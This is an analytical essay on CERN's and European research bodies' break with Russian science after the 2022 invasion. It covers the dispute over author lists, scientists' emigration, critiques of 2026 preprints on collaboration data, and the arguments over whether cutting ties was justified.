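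The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that in August 2023, CERN confidentially told its Council that 55 scientists from Russia and Belarus were "mission critical" to the LHC. CERN had also identified about 100 potential "security problems", but the two sources who confirmed the figure would not say what the term meant. It could refer to danger to the scientists, danger from them, or both.

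About 90 scientists at CERN found new affiliations in Europe or the United States, though Swissinfo puts the number at around 100. CERN has not published a breakdown of these cases, so it is unclear whether a scientist's usefulness to the LHC counted for more than the danger they faced at home. In late December 2023, about 20 scientists who might not want to return to Russia were still looking for a post. A few were still looking when CERN's agreement with Russia expired in November 2024.

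Most people got no such offer. Andrei Seryakov, a physicist from St Petersburg who worked at CERN for ten years, said in T-invariant's *Kovalchuk proposes that our scientists become a dish on the table* (2024) that about 800 physicists had to stop, and that nobody in the world would create so many jobs. His figure may include people who had already left. CERN's spokesman gave a lower figure of around 500 in 2024, according to Swissinfo, but that is still about five times the number who found posts elsewhere.

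CERN treated Russian scientists who left an experiment like anyone else who leaves one, keeping their names on its papers for a year. Roughly 100 doctoral students got an extra year of data access to finish their theses.

Seryakov objected to the comparison with ordinary leavers because the Russians had not chosen to go. Physicists will publish papers from the existing data for decades, and people who helped collect it will no longer be listed as authors. He considers this a copyright problem and has suggested going to a European court. John Ellis, a theorist at King's College London who spent 38 years at CERN, similarly told The Geneva Observer that scientific tradition gives people the right to sign results they helped produce. A year is reasonable for someone moving to another experiment, but it is too little recognition for someone who spent ten years building a detector.

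The break hurt young physicists first. CERN stopped giving new contracts to people at Russian institutes in March 2022, so a student who started a physics degree in Moscow that autumn never had a chance to join an LHC experiment through a Russian university. A senior Russian physicist on ATLAS told T-invariant that he and his colleagues had tried for two years to persuade CERN to admit at least some young people. Fedor Ratnikov, who works on another LHC experiment, LHCb, said in T-invariant's *Political particle accelerator* (2024) that a third of the young people in the field seemed to have left, though he called this a subjective impression.

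Seryakov estimates that only about 15% of the physicists who analyse LHC data could retrain for the new collider in Dubna. He studies collisions between heavy ions, which the Dubna machine will also produce. Physicists who study the Higgs boson experimentally can do so only at the LHC.

CERN treated Russian scientists less harshly than it had treated Yugoslav scientists in 1992, when it applied a UN embargo by shutting down computer links and stopping all shipments of scientific material. Nataša Raičević, a physicist from Montenegro who works on the CMS experiment, recalls the embargo in a paper by Albrecht and colleagues. She thinks CERN was gentler with the Russians partly because they contributed far more to its work, and partly because the UN had not ordered sanctions.

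### The dispute over author lists

Papers from the big LHC experiments normally name every member of the collaboration and their institute, which for CMS meant about 2,350 authors in 2022. After the invasion, some members refused to appear on papers that listed Russian institutes, but leaving those institutes out could be risky for the Russian authors.

The LHC experiments responded at first by posting papers online that credited no individual or institute. A CMS paper posted on 26 April 2022, for example, listed "CMS Collaboration" as its only author.

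Final publication stalled, and by June researchers estimated that dozens of ATLAS papers were waiting, Research Professional News reported in *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*. *More on Science in the age of Ukraine* (2022), a blog post from that November, describes the four large experiments sending papers to journals for review while still disagreeing about how to list the authors. The delay therefore affected the published record more than physicists' access to the results, but it still mattered to anyone who needed publications for a job application, including the Russians trying to leave.

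The German research funder DFG advised against joint papers with people at Russian institutions but left the decision to researchers. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in France banned such papers, and European XFEL in Germany put them through a special review. The DFG's advice allowed for papers from past projects, but this exception was difficult to apply in particle physics. Allen Caldwell, spokesperson for AWAKE, a smaller CERN experiment, said in Research Professional News that someone who helps to build an apparatus contributes to every later experiment that uses it (*Some in sector warn of practical issues with Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft recommendation*). For example, a Russian team that built part of a detector in 2005 would have contributed to a measurement made with it in 2022.

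Some collaborations outside CERN continued to list every institute on their papers. Belle II, a Japanese particle physics experiment with about 1,000 members from 26 countries, decided in June 2022 to list none. Boštjan Golob, who chaired its institutional board, said the aim was to support Ukrainian colleagues and condemn Russia while continuing to work with individual Russians.

Belle II's solution drew criticism from different sides. Serhii Nazarovets, a Ukrainian researcher who studies scientific publishing, asked why other scientists should suffer "because of the guilt of the Russians". Caldwell reported that many people expected institutions to insist on being named in print. Poland's science ministry then said the policy broke its funding rules, according to Research Professional News' *Poland's science ministry says collaboration policy of Belle II experiment violates funding*. The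 ministry's objection set back the search for a solution at CERN too.

In February 2023, after what Raičević describes as many rounds of secret voting, the LHC experiments settled how to list authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes. Board members from the four collaborations voted on three options, and "option C" won the most support, according to Parsamyan and Tessarotto's slides, *Author list in publications* (2023). Option C keeps these authors' names but replaces each institute with the phrase "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN."

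Parsamyan and Tessarotto proposed that COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment, also stop naming these institutes in its papers. The same phrase would replace the names of the Lebedev Physical Institute, the institute at Protvino and Tomsk Polytechnic University. JINR would appear only as "an international laboratory", even though it later kept its agreement with CERN.

Van Mechelen's *Science4Peace in difficult times* describes the LHC's solution and the final version of Belle II's. Both use ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifying number.

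| On the published paper | LHC experiments | Belle II |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Printed, with ORCID where available | Printed, with ORCID |
| Russian institutes | Replaced by the phrase | Left out |
| Other institutes | Printed | Left out |
| Funders | Russian and Belarusian funders and JINR left out | Listed, with a note that this endorses nobody's statements |

Belle II originally planned to thank no national funders, but later added an acknowledgement of those who had paid for the detector before the war.

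Under the LHC compromise, journals still received the full list of institutes, including the Russian ones, in a form they did not publish. An institute or funder could also ask the experiment for a certificate confirming the institute's contribution. A Russian institute could presumably show this certificate to its ministry, but it could no longer use the papers to advertise its place at CERN.

*A Science4Peace initiative* (2024) calls the decision discriminatory because it singled out authors by the country of their institute. The description is fair, and Belle II showed that a collaboration could treat everyone alike. But individual Russians kept their names on the papers, the credit that matters most for a scientific career, and the experiments could publish again. A Russian physicist looking for a job abroad was probably better off with those papers than with another year of argument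 about fairness.

### The scientists' letter and the rectors' statement

Several thousand Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the war. T-invariant published it on the day of the invasion, and *On the War in Ukraine* (Glashow, 2022) republished it in English. The signatories demanded an immediate end to the fighting and wrote "Let's do science, not war!", in the version quoted in DUB's *German scientific community puts collaboration with Russia on hold*. They also expected isolation, warning that Russia had made itself a pariah and that they could no longer do their work properly without colleagues abroad.

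The letter eventually had more than 8,500 signatures. Hundreds of Russian physicists working with CERN signed their own protest. According to The Geneva Observer, the organisers of a petition by Russian scientists removed the signatories' names after Moscow began cracking down on dissent.

The heads of hundreds of Russian universities and research institutions signed a statement that supported the war and called on people to "rally around our President". Anatoly Romanyuk, who leads a Russian group on ATLAS, told T-invariant that the politicians on the CERN Council took the statement very seriously. He thought they should not have, given how its organisers had collected the signatures.

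The two documents support an affiliation rule less strongly than the apparent split between institutions and scientists suggests. A rector who refused to sign might have lost the job, so a signature is weak evidence of private opinion. It does show that the institution would publicly back the government when it mattered, which is a reason not to lend that institution prestige. The scientists' letter is better evidence of what its signatories believed, because they took a risk by signing, but they chose to take part and may not have been typical of Russian scientists.

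### Can a rule separate people from their institutes?

Opponents of the break said CERN was punishing people for their employer's conduct. The World Federation of Scientific Workers' statement *The CERN decision to end cooperation* (2022) condemned "indiscriminate sanctions" that affect scientists' lives and work. The Science4Peace Forum, which physicists at CERN and DESY founded in March 2022, argued that the measures often hurt colleagues who had endangered themselves by condemning the war.

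Police arrested Leonid Rybnikov, a mathematician at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, on 1 March 2022 for writing slogans against the war and Putin, and he spent two weeks in jail. He then found a temporary post near Paris, so a rule against scientists affiliated with Russian institutions would not have excluded him. Such a rule spared opponents of the war only if they could leave Russia, and would have excluded a colleague who took the same risk but had to stay in Moscow to look after a parent.

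Seryakov lost his positions in both Russia and the West. St Petersburg State University did not renew his contract in January 2024, which he and T-invariant attribute to his opposition to the war, and he left CERN that autumn. His case also shows that working for a Russian institute is a poor indicator of support for the government.

Some scientists wanted to judge people by their views. Alex Buchel, a Ukrainian string theorist in Canada, told Physics Today that anyone who wanted to publish or collaborate with the West should have to say publicly that they did not support the war. He no longer looked at applications from Russian postdocs and students, because he did not want to second-guess their opinions. Requiring a public statement would be fairer to outspoken opponents of the war than a rule based on affiliation, such as CERN's. But people in Russia would have to risk prison to meet the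 requirement, which they did not have to do under CERN's rule, and anyone abroad could meet it by lying.

A neutral affiliation might have let Russian scientists stay at CERN without their institutes. In early 2024, some physicists proposed an "International Laboratory of Elementary Particle Physics", with offices in countries such as Armenia, Turkey or South Africa, which Russian scientists could list as their affiliation at CERN. Others wanted to use JINR for this purpose. Neither option was available by the time the agreement expired, and Seryakov says that Kovalchuk threatened to dismiss physicists who tried to use a neutral affiliation.

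The opposite criticism is that scientists cannot be separated so easily from their institutes. A physicist who works at CERN and then returns to Novosibirsk brings back skills the institute can use and a connection it can boast of. Oleksandr Gamayun, a Ukrainian physicist in Warsaw, found it hard to keep working even with Russians he knew well and liked, because he saw their affiliation as "a representative of the regime". He put their joint work on hold and hoped they would move abroad.

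Sasha Glazov, the DESY physicist from Dubna, thinks the military danger is small. In the paper by Albrecht and colleagues, he argues that scientists on Russian military projects do not publish in open journals. That may be true of current weapons researchers, but a physicist who publishes openly now could still move to a military project later. Glazov himself warned Physics Today that young physicists who could no longer work at CERN might use their skills for Russian military aims.

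People involved in CERN's decision feared that some scientists who had to leave might support the war and end up contributing to it, according to The Geneva Observer. The danger of transferring knowledge is therefore a reason both to stop training people who will go back and to avoid sending home those CERN has already trained. About 90 of the scientists got jobs in Europe, which dealt with both problems in their cases.

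The separation was easier for theorists. A physicist at the University of British Columbia told Physics Today that he and about six others in the United States, Europe and Russia still met on Zoom to discuss quantum gravity. They assumed that Russian intelligence was listening and were careful about what they said. Their work did not require a laboratory, shared equipment or official permission. Experimental physicists need all three, so an institutional break can end their work even when every colleague abroad wants to continue.

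### Russia's programme for returning physicists

In February 2026, Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said that a programme to employ physicists returning from CERN would start that year, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). He had announced the previous September that the programme was ready. He said many physicists had already returned and could help with large projects such as a new synchrotron near Novosibirsk, a research reactor in Gatchina, the Baikal neutrino observatory and the collider in Dubna.

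Krasnikov did not say how many posts the programme would offer or how many people had returned, so his claim is hard to check. Most of the excluded physicists already worked in Russia, which limits the number who could return. Seryakov thought perhaps a few dozen had lived near CERN year-round. The Geneva Observer's figures suggest a higher number, around 170, because about a third of the roughly 500 scientists from Russia and Belarus who remained in late 2023 lived in the Geneva area. Some of them have since found jobs in the West.

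The programme may still appeal to physicists who found no post abroad, but joining it could make returning to Western science harder. Krasnikov also mentioned the synchrotron at the Kurchatov Institute, which is under US and Ukrainian sanctions. An American laboratory that was free to hire a physicist from CERN in 2024 might hesitate to work with the same person at Kurchatov.

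## What did the break change?

Researchers in Western Europe publish a smaller share of their physics papers with Russian colleagues than they did in 2010. Thousands of researchers have left Russia, and those who stayed work more with China. But most of these changes began before 2022, and nobody has yet worked out how much the institutions' decisions added to them. There is no evidence that the break affected the war.

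The most recent figures come from three preprints of 2026, which their authors posted online without waiting for a journal to review them.

### Joint papers with EU countries

*Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) covers nine of the fourteen current EU members that joined before 2004. The data come from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly publications, and include only articles cited at least once. Hladchenko separated papers written with one foreign country from those written with two or more, then fitted a trend to each partner country's share.

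| Papers with Russia | 2010 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy, multi-country | 24.3% | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| Physics and astronomy, two-country | 5.9% | Not stated | 3.5% |
| Medicine, multi-country | Not stated | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Social sciences and humanities, multi-country | Not stated | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Russia's share of multi-country physics papers fell by 9.5 percentage points between 2010 and 2024, but only 2.1 points of that decline came after 2021. Two-country collaboration stayed largely stable after 2021 in every field. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that Russia had already lost most of its place in European physics before the invasion, or that the break made little difference.

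The figures cannot support that conclusion, because all three physics percentages appear to lie on one straight line. Hladchenko's model assumes that each partner's share in a field changes by the same amount every year. A fall from 24.3% to 14.8% over 14 years is about 0.68 percentage points a year, or 2.0 points in three years, which is almost exactly the reported fall since 2021. The 2021–2024 figures are therefore comparable with those for 2010–2024 but add no information to them. If the real share had held steady until 2021 and then collapsed, the model would still have shown a gradual decline.

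The actual values for 2024 are weak evidence of a later drop. In medicine, the fitted line rises to 4.7% in 2024, but the actual values for the nine countries that year ranged from 2.2% to 4.2% and averaged 3.4%. In the social sciences and humanities, the line reaches 3.2%, but no country exceeded 2.9%. This pattern would be expected if collaboration had grown for years and then fallen after the invasion. If so, Hladchenko's finding that joint work in medicine increased after 2021 may be wrong. The evidence is weak because the fitted levels are unreliable. For example, an appendix to the preprint gives the same 9.5-point fall in physics as a drop from 19.6% to 10.1%.

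The percentages must be shares of each type of paper, two-country or multi-country, although the methods section describes them as shares of a country's entire output. Austria's figures for medical papers with other EU-14 countries are 53.1% for two-country papers and 84.7% for multi-country papers, which cannot both be shares of the same total. So 14.8% means that Russia took part in about one in seven multi-country physics papers, and its part in European physics as a whole was smaller. Russia's share can also fall without any loss of joint papers if Europeans publish more with other countries. China's share of multi-country physics papers nearly doubled over the same period, from 13.1% to 25.9%.

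### Large experiments and late papers

A few very large experiments can dominate the physics figures. An LHC paper with over 2,000 authors counts as a joint paper with Russia for every country on the author list, even if only one author works at a Russian institute. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) found 2,309 publications with Russian participation and more than 1,000 authors between 2000 and 2023. They make up only about 0.15% of the 1.5 million Russian publications in Ding's data, but a single one can raise the count for all nine of Hladchenko's countries.

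In early 2023 the LHC experiments decided to stop naming Russian institutes on their papers, which may have distorted these figures further. A database that reads affiliations from published papers may no longer recognise authors at those institutes as working in Russia. Some of the apparent decline could therefore come from the new wording, even though the same physicists continued the same work. This is an inference from the experiments' rules and would need checking against the database's records.

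Publication delays, by contrast, hide real declines. According to Ding, a finished project commonly takes several months, and sometimes more than a year, to appear in a database. A German and a Russian chemist who finished their experiments in January 2022 could easily have published in 2023, after their institutions had stopped cooperating. Hladchenko includes only cited articles, which makes the last years even harder to judge because new papers have had little time to attract citations.

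CERN's break with Russia came too late to show up in Hladchenko's data. Their agreement expired only a month before the data ends, and former members' names stayed on papers for another year. Any effect on particle physics papers would begin to appear only in data from 2025 and 2026.

### Where the databases disagree

The choice of database also matters. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (Hladchenko, 2026) compared OpenAlex with Scopus, a commercial database, using a measure called the relative intensity of collaboration. For Germany and Russia, this is Russia's share of the papers that have a German author divided by its share of the papers that do not. If 4% of the papers with a German author also have a Russian author, compared with 2% of the other papers, the result is 2, meaning Germans work with Russians twice as often as expected.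 A result of 1 means they work together exactly as often as expected.

| Intensity of collaboration with Russia, 2013–2024 | OpenAlex | Scopus |
|---|---|---|
| EU-14, two-country papers | Falls, and stays below the expected level | Falls slightly |
| Thirteen newer EU members, two-country papers | Rises markedly, to twice the expected level | Falls slightly |
| EU-14, multi-country papers | Falls, but still above the expected level in 2024 | Same |
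| Thirteen newer EU members, multi-country papers | Falls, but still about 2.5 times the expected level in 2024 | Same |

OpenAlex and Scopus disagree most sharply about the countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards. In OpenAlex, their two-country work with Russia became much more intense, which would be surprising in a group that includes Poland and the Czech Republic. In Scopus, it declined slightly. One possible reason is that OpenAlex covers many two-country papers in journals that Scopus leaves out, some of which may be regional journals where Russians and their neighbours have long published together. OpenAlex also has incomplete affiliations for around 30% of authors each year, and its cited articles for 2024 include about 30% fewer international papers than those in Scopus. It would be unwise to base an argument on the OpenAlex result alone.

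Hladchenko concludes from the multi-country figures that collaboration between the EU and Russia "remained resilient" after the invasion, perhaps because Russians stayed in joint projects without EU money. Some certainly did, at CERN for example. But the intensity measure is a poor test of resilience because it compares Russia's share of one set of countries' papers with its share of the rest of the world's. If the share of papers with Russian co-authors fell from 4% to 2% in Germany and from 2% to 1% everywhere else, the intensity would still be 2, even though Germany's rate of collaboration with Russia had halved.

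### Researchers who left Russia

Ding tried to measure emigration by tracking the institutions that researchers list on their papers. The study covers publications from 2000 to 2023 and about 888,000 people linked to Russian institutions. Ding counted researchers as having left once their papers listed only foreign institutions. By this measure, over 5,500 researchers left Russia in 2023, mainly for countries such as the United States, China, Germany and the United Kingdom. Over 1,600 left Ukraine that year.

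To estimate how much the war changed these numbers, Ding used interrupted time-series analysis, which compares the years after an event with the trend before it. Ding fitted a line to the number of departures each year and allowed it to jump and change slope in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and again in 2022. An upward jump means that more people left straight away, and a steeper slope means that departures then grew faster from year to year.

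| Estimated change in yearly departures | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2014 | −822 (not statistically significant) | −581 (not statistically significant) |
| Extra growth per year after 2014 | +697 | +355 |
| Jump in 2022 | +3,294 | +1,120 |
| Further extra growth per year after 2022 | +2,929 | +2,909 |

The dramatic estimates for 2022 rest on very little data. Ding estimated both a jump and a slope from only two yearly totals for the period from the invasion onwards, those for 2022 and 2023. A straight line can always pass exactly through two points, so no data remain to test how well it fits.

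The estimates also contradict the departures that Ding reports. The model counts 2022 as the first year after the invasion and 2023 as the second, so for Ukraine it implies 1,120 plus twice 2,909, or about 6,900, extra departures in 2023. That is more than four times the number who left that year. For Russia it implies about 9,200 extra departures, but the total was just over 5,500.

The counting also has problems. Ding's formal definition covers only people who published nothing from their home country after 2014. Read literally, it excludes a physicist who published from Moscow in 2018 and moved to Germany in 2022. A supplementary note describes a different rule, based on each year's papers, that would include that physicist. The sample also includes only people who had published by 2013, so it misses younger researchers, who may be the most likely to leave.

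Ding argues that gaps in OpenAlex could create a false break only if the amount of missing information changed at the same time as the events, which it did. Across the whole database, the share of works with no country attached fell from 42% in 2021 to 35% in 2022, then returned to 42% in 2023. Ding's data are more complete than the full database for the people included, but someone whose papers lack a country never enters the sample.

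Given these problems, the evidence supports only the modest finding that recorded departures from Russia rose, starting around 2020. Ding suggests that some researchers expected trouble and left early.

A separate estimate of the loss is lower. According to Ding, a 2025 study by Lovakov found that Russia was losing about 0.8% of its active researchers a year, net of arrivals, across nearly all fields. Ding counted about 283,000 researchers who published from Russia in 2021, so that rate would mean a net loss of about 2,300 people a year. The two estimates need not conflict, since Ding counted only departures.

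The number of people publishing from Russian institutions fell 18%, from about 283,000 in 2021 to about 232,000 in 2023, and emigration explains only a small part of that drop. Other researchers may have stopped publishing, lost access to journals or moved to journals that OpenAlex does not cover, and some papers from 2023 may not have reached the database yet.

Being on sanctions lists might explain much less of the 20–25% drop in publications at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) than its rector suggested. If the number of people publishing across Russia fell by 18%, MIPT may have done only slightly worse than the country as a whole. The comparison is rough, because the rector was counting papers rather than people, and RBC gives no dates for MIPT's drop.

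Scientists who left did not always find equivalent work. Ding found that in most host countries, Russian emigrants appeared less often as first or last author, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the head of the group. They appeared more often in the middle of the author list. Ukrainian emigrants had similar difficulty in most large host countries. Ding suggests that Russians may have lacked dedicated support and that sanctions may have made hosts cautious, but the author lists cannot show why. A scientist who joins an established group in a new country would often start in a junior position even in peacetime.

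### New partners

Russian institutions' choice of partners gives the clearest sign of a change after 2021. Ding calculated how the international collaborations of researchers who stayed in Russia were divided among regions:

| Partner region | 2013 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Northern Europe | 40.7% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Northern America | 18.4% | 13.3% | Not stated |
| East and South-East Asia, mainly China | 5.5% | Not stated | 12.6% |
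| West and Central Asia | 2.4% | Not stated | 6.6% |

Western and Northern Europe's share fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 2013 and 2021, then by 2.5 points a year over the next two years. Because of publication delays, these figures probably understate the later fall. The number of joint papers with the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy also dropped between 2021 and 2023, so growth elsewhere does not fully explain the lower share.

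In materials science, Germany's average share of Russia's collaborations fell from 18.6% in 2010–2013 to 16.2% in 2014–2021 and 10.5% from 2022, while China's rose from 2.0% before 2014 to 9.2% from 2022. In the social sciences, a large group of smaller partners gained more than China did. Their share grew from 37.5% to 64.4%, while China's reached only 7.5% and the United States' halved to 12.0%.

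Russian scientists have therefore turned towards China, but so have scientists elsewhere. In engineering, China's share of Russian collaborations rose from 1.4% before 2014 to 12.9% after 2022. In the nine EU countries, according to Hladchenko, China's share of two-country engineering papers rose from 3.4% in 2010 to 14.8% in 2024. The two authors count papers differently, but both increases come to about 11 percentage points. China became a bigger scientific partner for almost everyone in these years, so Russia would probably have worked with it more even without a war.

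The evidence for a turn towards India is weaker. Researchers who stayed in Russia published more joint papers with colleagues in India between 2021 and 2023, but their joint papers with Turkey, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan also increased. Ding gives no share for India to compare with China's.

Some ties barely changed. In physics and astronomy, the United States' share of Russian collaborations was 14.6% in both 2014–2021 and the years after. Ding takes this as a sign that "big science" is resilient. However, the main analysis leaves out papers with more than 100 authors, and if this figure follows the same rule, it excludes nearly all papers from the large LHC experiments.

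Joint appointments with foreign institutions also did not become less common among researchers still publishing from Russia, at least until 2023. The number who listed both a Russian and a foreign institution on a paper fell from 22,370 in 2021 to 19,477 in 2023. But the total number of researchers publishing from Russia fell faster, so the proportion with a foreign affiliation rose slightly, from 7.9% to 8.4%.

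### Why the institutions' share is unknown

None of these studies separates the effects of the institutions' decisions from those of everything else that happened to Russian science after February 2022. The database might show that a materials scientist in Dresden and a colleague in Novosibirsk published a paper together every year until 2022 and then stopped, but it wouldn't show why. The DFG may have ended their project. A sanctions listing may have made it illegal to send an instrument, or a bank may have refused to transfer the money for one. The Russian may have failed to get a visa, or the German may no longer have wanted to continue.

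When a scientist emigrates, the statistics can show a lost tie with Russia even though the collaboration continues. If a Russian scientist moves to Dresden and keeps working with the same German colleague, their new papers count as purely German, because the rule is meant to assign papers to countries by affiliation.

Russian policy also discouraged cooperation with Germany. The authorities prompted the DFG to close its Moscow office, and Ding points to Priority 2030, a government programme that stresses technological independence and rewards cooperation with countries such as China and India. A Russian university might therefore have turned away from Germany even if the German organisations had never frozen their ties.

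Ding says that the results should not be read as definitive causal effects. To check the analysis of changes in research topics, Ding divided researchers at random into two groups and found no significant difference between them. This shows that the method does not produce effects where none exist, but not that the war, let alone a university's decision, caused the changes in topics.

Better comparisons would help to isolate the effects of sanctions and of CERN's decision. Governments sanctioned some Russian institutes and not others, and on different dates, so researchers could check whether an institute's foreign papers fell faster after its listing than those of similar unlisted institutes. For CERN's decision, they could compare physicists at JINR, who kept their place in the LHC experiments, with those at the Russian institutes that had to leave in November 2024. This would take several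 more years of papers, and because JINR has more money and more foreign members than most of those institutes, any difference might not be due to CERN's decision alone.

### The war and weapons research

There is no evidence that the break shortened the war or slowed Russian weapons work. None of the three preprints measured either, and publications are a poor measure of weapons work because most of it is secret.

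Ding found that researchers who stayed in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, all fields with military uses. Ding attributes this to sanctions, which made equipment, supplies and foreign partners harder to get. If so, Russia may gradually lose expertise that its arms industry needs. But a physicist who moves from an open laboratory to a secret weapons project also stops publishing, so the same decline could accompany more military research. Ding's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

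A fall in publications reveals little about an institution's military work. MIPT, for example, reports publishing fewer papers but has a large state grant for drone research. The grant shows that the government wants drone research from MIPT, but not whether MIPT's drones are any good or whether they would be better if Western partners had stayed.

Measuring the effect of CERN's break on weapons would be harder still, because even Hryn'ova's research on JINR did not trace any CERN technology into a weapon. Without a known transfer, researchers have no specific loss to look for in Russian weapons production.

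## Was cutting the ties justified?

Research bodies had good reasons to stop working with Russian institutes that helped or endorsed the war, and to suspend other ties temporarily in protest. They had weaker reasons to cut off every state institute indefinitely.

Science|Business' *The conduct of science in times of war* presents the dispute as a conflict between two principles that most researchers accept, that science benefits from international collaboration and that unprovoked war is wrong. Supporters of the break appealed to the second principle in four ways. They wanted to avoid complicity, keep useful knowledge from the Russian military, put pressure on the Russian government, or condemn the invasion and show solidarity with Ukraine. These reasons often appear together in the same letter, but they depend on different facts and apply to different institutes.

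### Refusing complicity

People can refuse to take part in a wrong even if their refusal changes nothing. Mykola Semenyakin, the Ukrainian who left Skoltech on the day of the invasion, had gone to study in Moscow despite the annexation of Crimea because he thought working with good people there might be acceptable. He told Physics Today that after February 2022 it would no longer be ethical to work there while Russian attacks were killing people in Ukraine.

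This argument applies to a Russian institute only if the institute contributes to the war or endorses it, and if cooperation gives it some support, such as money or prestige. Institutes that develop weapons meet the first condition. Those whose heads signed the rectors' statement of 4 March 2022 also meet it, though less clearly. The statement eventually had 305 names, but Russia has about 700 higher education institutions, according to openDemocracy's *Академический бойкот и политические преследования*, so more than half of their heads had not signed.

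Some European bodies acted selectively. The European University Association suspended Russian universities because their leaders had signed a statement supporting the invasion. Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, suspended the one signatory among its members (Petersen and Verkhratsky, 2022, *The Responsibility of Scientists in a Time of War*).

Complicity is a good reason to cut off some institutes, but it does not justify the German freeze, which covered all state institutions without accusing any of them of helping the war. If state funding and control were enough to make an institute complicit, a Russian botany department would be complicit merely by being public, and so would public universities in any country whose government started an unjust war.

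### Denying useful knowledge to the military

In 2022, the scientific committee of Ukraine's national council on science and technology argued that military power rests largely on scientific achievements, so other countries had to cut Russia off from those achievements. It wanted Russian academics to lose access even to publications.

This argument holds if cooperation gives Russia something its military can use and cannot easily get elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning Putin’s Ukraine War* argues that Russian science depends on the West, citing a UNESCO figure that 24% of Russian papers from 2017 to 2019 had foreign co-authors. But the other 76% had none. Anyone can read a published paper, and a Russian laboratory that lost its journal subscriptions could ask a colleague in India for a copy. Training, access to equipment and other benefits of joint work are harder to replace.

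The argument is therefore strongest in fields such as drones, lasers and microelectronics. It would justify cutting ties with a drone laboratory even if all its staff opposed the invasion, but not with a medieval history department just because its rector supported the war. The physics union IUPAP similarly saw no reason to exclude Russian scientists as long as their work did not contribute to weapons capabilities.

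Outsiders can rarely check what a laboratory does for the military, as Tetiana Hryn'ova's research on Dubna showed. A Western laboratory could therefore reasonably refuse to work with a whole institute in a sensitive field, but that reason would not apply to a historian.

### Putting pressure on the government

Petersen and Verkhratsky, both physiologists at British universities, thought the only way to achieve peace was to put maximum pressure on groups that shape opinion inside Russia, and that these groups had to see that their international standing was in danger. Barsukova (2022) reported in *Ukrainian scientists ask international community not to fund Russian science* that within a week of the invasion, almost a thousand Ukrainian scientists had signed a petition with a similar aim. The signatories hoped sanctions would push Russian scientists to do more to stop the war.

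For the break to change Russian policy through pressure from Russian scientists, they would have to blame their own government, be able to influence it, and expect the West to restore ties if it changed course. The evidence is discouraging on all three points. The rectors published their statement a week after the German freeze began. Scientists who criticise the war face serious risks. UA.News' *Ukraine has called on the international scientific community to cease cooperation*, citing T-invariant, says that the FSB security service has summoned university staff for interviews, and that some lost their contracts after appearing on unofficial lists of "unreliable" people. And because the German organisations set no conditions for lifting the freeze, nobody in Moscow could argue for a specific concession that would end it.

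In *Science needs cooperation, not exclusion*, Hannes Jung (2024), a retired DESY physicist who helped to found the Science4Peace Forum, took up a Ukrainian colleague's question about whether sanctions on science help to stop the war. He answered that after two years they apparently did not. His test is too strict, since a measure can make a war harder to wage without ending it. But people who defend the break as pressure need to show that it has had some effect on the Russian government, and nobody has yet shown this.

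If the pressure did work, that would be a reason to cut off every institute, including those with no part in the war, because more scientists would then have cause to complain.

### Expressing condemnation and solidarity

CERN said it imposed its March 2022 restrictions out of solidarity with Ukrainians. That reason could justify them even if they had no effect on the war, but only if breaking ties expressed something a statement could not.

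Scientists can condemn an invasion without breaking off contact. In August 1968, days after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, physiologists met for a world congress in Washington. The organisers wanted no political statements, but at the closing ceremony the Nobel laureate John Eccles denounced the Soviet Union while officials tried to stop him. Petersen was there as a medical student. In 2022, the national academies of the G7 countries also explicitly condemned the Russian invasion.

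A break is more convincing than a speech because the institution gives something up. Many Ukrainian scientists asked for one, and because the solidarity was meant for them, they had some right to say what would count as solidarity. Since the message is for the Russian state, sending it can also justify measures against all state institutes, regardless of what each one has done.

But then the measures should be ones that people notice. Suspending Russia's observer status at CERN was a public rebuke. Cutting off a physicist in Novosibirsk from collision data added little to that rebuke and harmed the physicist a great deal.

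A freeze also weakens as a protest over time, since its fourth year adds little to the message of its first. Yet lifting it while the war continued would look like acceptance of the war. Institutions that cut ties in protest can therefore find it hard to restore them, which is a good reason to announce at the start a condition for resuming them, as the Czech Academy of Sciences did.

### The case for keeping the ties

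Supporters of cooperation argue that contact between scientists is most valuable when their governments are enemies. Jung recalls arriving at CERN as a student in the early 1980s and being able to talk openly with scientists from the Soviet Union and East Germany. John Ellis, a theorist who spent decades at CERN, writes in the collection by Albrecht and colleagues that discussions during a visit to CERN in the 1980s enabled delegates to a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev to break a deadlock in their negotiations. Götz Neuneck, in the same collection, points to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control in confidence for decades.

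Such contacts are also slow to rebuild. In *Scientists promoting peace*, Jung told Nordic Life Science that restoring pre-war trust could take many years or even decades. Science|Business's *The science world should keep talking to Russia* warned early on that cutting links could undermine Russia's dissident scientists.

Another argument against cutting ties is that, as a matter of principle, researchers should not lose their place in science because of what their government has done, whether or not their presence makes peace more likely. The International Science Council (ISC) has members in both Russia and Ukraine. Its statutes commit it to the free and responsible practice of science, and it promotes equal participation by scientists from all countries. Four days after the invasion, the ISC (2022) warned that isolating important scientific communities is "detrimental to all". It repeated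 its commitment a year later, and in June 2025 the ISC (2025) again insisted that international collaboration must continue.

The break also harms research. *A Science4Peace initiative*, a paper with 26 authors, objects that CERN's decision denied Russian and Belarusian scientists access to data and equipment they jointly own. It also asks whether countries in Asia, Africa and South America will still invest in large projects if they can later be excluded for political reasons. Tarmo Soomere, the president of the Estonian Academy of Sciences, called the break necessary but feared losing "much of the momentum that drives our world towards better solutions", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Russian scientists*.

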